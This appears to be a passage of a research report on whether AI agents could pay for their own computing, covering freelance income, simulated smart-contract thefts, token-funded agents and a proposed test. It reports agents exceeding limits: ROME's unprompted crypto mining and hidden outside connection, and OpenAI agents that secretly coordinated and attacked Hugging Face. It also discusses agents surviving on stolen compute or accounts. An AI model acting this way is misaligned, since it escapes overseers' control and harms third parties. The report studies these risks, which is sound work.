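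A self-funding agent could take only the jobs it does well instead of doing a whole profession's work. The early successes clustered in a few kinds of work, including sound effects, logos and written reports. The agent would still have to compete with other agents doing the same, and Ball expects that competition to push prices down to roughly the cost of computing.

Qu and colleagues cite the one report of real income from ordinary online work, in which an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week through a platform. At that rate it would earn about $857 in a 30-day month, more than the hypothetical agent's $720 bill. But a single week doesn't show whether the income would last, and the figure leaves out the agent's costs. Platforms that pay writers also usually need to send the money to an account in a person's name.

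### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues worked with Anthropic to study theft from smart contracts as a source of income for AI agents. A flaw in a contract's code can let a thief take its money without deceiving anyone. The team collected 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and had agents attack copies of them on simulated blockchains, without attacking any live contract.

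Ten models together produced working attacks on 207 of the contracts, worth $550.1 million at the prices on the days of the real thefts. Because some of the models may have read about those thefts in their training data, the team looked separately at contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced working attacks on 19 of these, worth at most $4.6 million.

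Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92% of that value. The other 17 were worth about $22,000 each on average, so an agent's income would depend heavily on whether it found one of the rare large ones. The simulation also started each agent with a million of the blockchain's own coins. An agent with a few hundred dollars might not have been able to carry out every attack.

The $4.6 million is also revenue before subtracting the cost of finding flawed contracts. The researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw, but a real thief would have to pay to search the sound ones as well. To estimate that cost, the team ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in October 2025 on copies of 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

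That left $218, about 6% of the revenue. If GPT-5 had missed the less valuable flaw, it would have lost nearly $1,000. If it had paid 6% in fees to convert the proceeds into dollars, it would have made almost nothing. The hypothetical agent that loses 24% of its money at the exchange would have made a net loss of about $670.

The agent couldn't repeat the scan the next day and expect the same result, because it would have to wait for people to create more contracts. The 2,849 contracts had appeared over six months, or about 475 a month. At the same rate of success, an agent that checked each month's new contracts would take in about $616 a month and spend $579, leaving about $36 for its server and other expenses.

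Another attacker might also exploit a flaw before an agent does. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A volunteer rescued the money in the other contract and returned it to its owners. But that second contract had held much more money in June, when the same attack could have taken nearly $19,000 instead of about $2,500. An agent that found the flaw then would have made a large profit, so the near break-even result depends a good deal on the date of the scan.

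GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are now more than a year old. They passed on 1.7% and 2.1% of the freelance projects respectively, compared with 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Xiao and colleagues found that the revenue from successful attacks had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, though they expected this to slow. The latest Claude models needed roughly a third as much text to produce a successful attack as models three generations earlier. The cost of a scan wouldn't necessarily fall by as much, because most of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing.

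A newer model would therefore probably make a larger profit on the same contracts, but an agent might not be able to buy its help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity safeguards on the version open to all customers. No seller reads the requests sent to an open-weight model on rented chips, but renting chips for the largest of these models costs far more than a scan like this would earn. Developers can also use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

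### Agents funded by tokens

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, is probably the best-known agent associated with a fortune. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, screened its posts and managed its wallet. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it money, and in October 2024 someone else created GOAT, a joke token that the chatbot promoted. Admirers sent some of the tokens to its wallet. The chatbot attracted the money through its writing but relied on people to manage the funds and keep the software running.

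*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study connected with the cryptocurrency research initiative IC3, classes Truth Terminal as an agent that gives investment advice and lists it with $17,485 under management in November 2025. Truth Terminal's posts described trades, but Yu, Zhao and Sui found no public address where they could check them.

Yu and colleagues started from about 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that advertised AI, found 1,035 that offered trading or investment, and examined ten of them closely. Only three actively traded with pooled funds. Five gave advice or simulated trades, and two followed passive strategies such as depositing money to earn interest. The team chose large projects of different kinds, so the ten aren't a random sample.

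The researchers couldn't confirm that software alone made the trades at any of the ten projects. Four had public wallet addresses, but a blockchain shows only that a transaction was validly signed, and a person can produce the same signature as an agent. ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building agents, offers trading as an optional add-on, and outsiders can't see which add-ons an agent uses. Members of the ElizaOS team told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

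Yu and colleagues studied 11 agent treasuries on the Solana blockchain and found more than $30 million in unrealized gains. The 925,323 people who held the agents' tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million, and the tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their highest prices.

The treasuries' gains are therefore poor evidence that agents can trade profitably. An agent can get money by selling its own token to speculators, whether or not it does anything useful, but the buyers may disappear when the fashion passes. Selling the tokens also lowers the value of those it still holds. AIXBT, an agent that offers trading ideas, had 421,080 token holders but only $3,393 under management, less than a cent per holder.

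A clearer test of trading would give an agent somebody else's money and track the results. Alpha Arena, a live trading contest between language models, is a test of roughly this kind, and held $42,400 in November 2025. Even if a model makes a profit, the organisers own the capital and can end the contest. An agent with only $720 to invest would need to double it every month to pay its bills from profits alone.

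Spore.fun launched in 2024. Hu and Fangting describe its agents as having their own wallets and social media accounts, launching tokens to pay their running costs, and creating successors. The agents run inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. An agent can generate its private key there, so nobody else has a copy.

Hu and Fangting cite a field study of Spore.fun that observed some agents surviving and others dying out under real market pressure. This makes Spore.fun the closest of these cases to an agent that funds itself, but its income came from token buyers, so it doesn't show that an agent can find customers for a service. A sealed key prevents whoever runs the machine from spending the agent's money, but they can still turn the machine off.

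Most developers may not want to give up that much control. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their income, because developers will want to profit from the agents they build. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the agent by withdrawing the money.

### ROME and the OpenAI agents

A research team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the agent tried to mine cryptocurrency (use computing power to earn new coins) and set off internal security alarms. It also opened a hidden connection to a computer outside the system. The researchers wrote that no prompt had asked for either action. They then tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

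Mining is normally profitable only if the coins are worth more than the computing costs. ROME used the researchers' computers, so it could have earned something even at a rate that would lose money for a miner who paid for chips. It is unclear whose address would have received the coins. The episode shows that training can produce money-making behaviour that nobody intended, but there is no sign that ROME spent anything or was trying to pay for its own survival.

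The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got much further into the outside world. But Ball notes in *Hyperdimensional* that they never copied their model or tried to obtain other computing resources, so he calls them "rogue" but not truly "sovereign". *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes later revelations that the agents had been communicating and working together before the attack.

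That the agents got into another company's systems suggests that a lack of skill was not the main thing keeping them on OpenAI's computers. They may have had no reason to leave, since OpenAI was already paying for everything they needed. An agent that expected to lose its computing might behave differently, and the incident is little guide to how well it would do.

The cases differ most in who controlled the money and who paid the bills:

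| Case | Who held the keys? | Who paid for the computing? | Did an exchange take part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | Nobody, as no client paid | The testers | No |
| Smart-contract study | The agents, on simulated blockchains | The researchers | No |
| Blog-writing agent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | Ayrey and backers | GOAT traded on exchanges, but the wallet's use of them is unclear |
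| Projects in the IC3 study | Users, operators or agents, often impossible to tell | Mostly unclear | Mainly decentralised exchanges |
| Spore.fun | The agents, inside protected hardware | The agents, from token sales | None reported |
| ROME | No wallet reported | The research team | None reported |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No wallet reported | OpenAI | None reported |

No exchange stopped an agent in any of these cases, or had an obvious chance to. The cases are weak evidence of how well an exchange could stop an agent if it tried, because almost all the agents had a sponsor and few needed to turn cryptocurrency into dollars.

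### Computing without a payment

An agent might avoid paying for computing by running on stolen computing power, using an account stolen from a paying customer, or having a human accomplice cover its bills. In each case the agent makes no payment that an exchange could refuse or a stablecoin issuer could freeze. Its own costs are also close to zero, so it could meet the break-even condition without earning anything.

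Other people can still stop an agent that runs on stolen computing. The owner of a stolen machine may notice unusual activity, as the ROME team did, and can disconnect the machine. The owner of a stolen account may notice the bill, and the company that sells the computing can close the account. Large models make theft harder to hide because they need many expensive chips, which their owners usually want for other uses. A smaller model would be easier to hide, though probably worse at earning money or avoiding detection.

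An accomplice may be harder to stop, because paying for somebody else's computing is usually legal. The accomplice can use an ordinary bank card, and the seller will see an identified customer whose payments clear. Ball writes that he has met people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release self-sovereign agents. Such a person could pay for the first few months and then stop. Investigators might be able to trace the sponsor through the card, but that wouldn't cut off an agent that had since started paying for its own computing.

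### How to test whether an agent can fund itself

Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together. The freelance index counts acceptable work, and the smart-contract scan compared simulated revenue with only one kind of cost. The x402 records show payments but do not reliably show who made a profit.

A direct test could give each of 30 agents a wallet with $720, enough to run for one month at $1 an hour, and tell it to earn money by lawful work. Each agent would pay for its own model requests, server, tools and transaction fees. The testers wouldn't add money, find customers or do any of the work. An agent that couldn't pay a bill would stop.

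Only payments from customers with no link to the agent or its developer should count as earnings. Otherwise an agent could appear successful because its developer was buying its services, as Ling and colleagues found in x402 payments. The testers should report gifts and token sales separately, because these may depend more on publicity than on the agent's work. Truth Terminal, for example, would do well on gifts and token sales but might earn nothing from customers.

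The main result would be the share of agents that still paid their own bills after six months without drawing down the original $720. A test of a few weeks could easily mislead, because an agent that scanned contracts at the rate in the 2025 study would find one flaw every three months on average and could go bankrupt while waiting for the next. If all 30 agents failed, the testers could be 95% confident that the true success rate for such agents was below about 10%.

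The same test could measure how much the agents depend on exchanges. The testers would choose 15 agents at random and give them access to an exchange account in a tester's name, with its ordinary fees and checks. The other 15 could receive and spend only cryptocurrency. If the second group failed much more often, that would show that access to an exchange matters a great deal. With so few agents, the test would detect only a large difference, such as 12 survivors in one group and four in the other.

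The testers would need to keep an off switch, forbid the agent from copying itself and watch for illegal work. These precautions would prevent the test from measuring how hard an agent is to shut down, but they wouldn't affect whether it earns enough to pay its bills.
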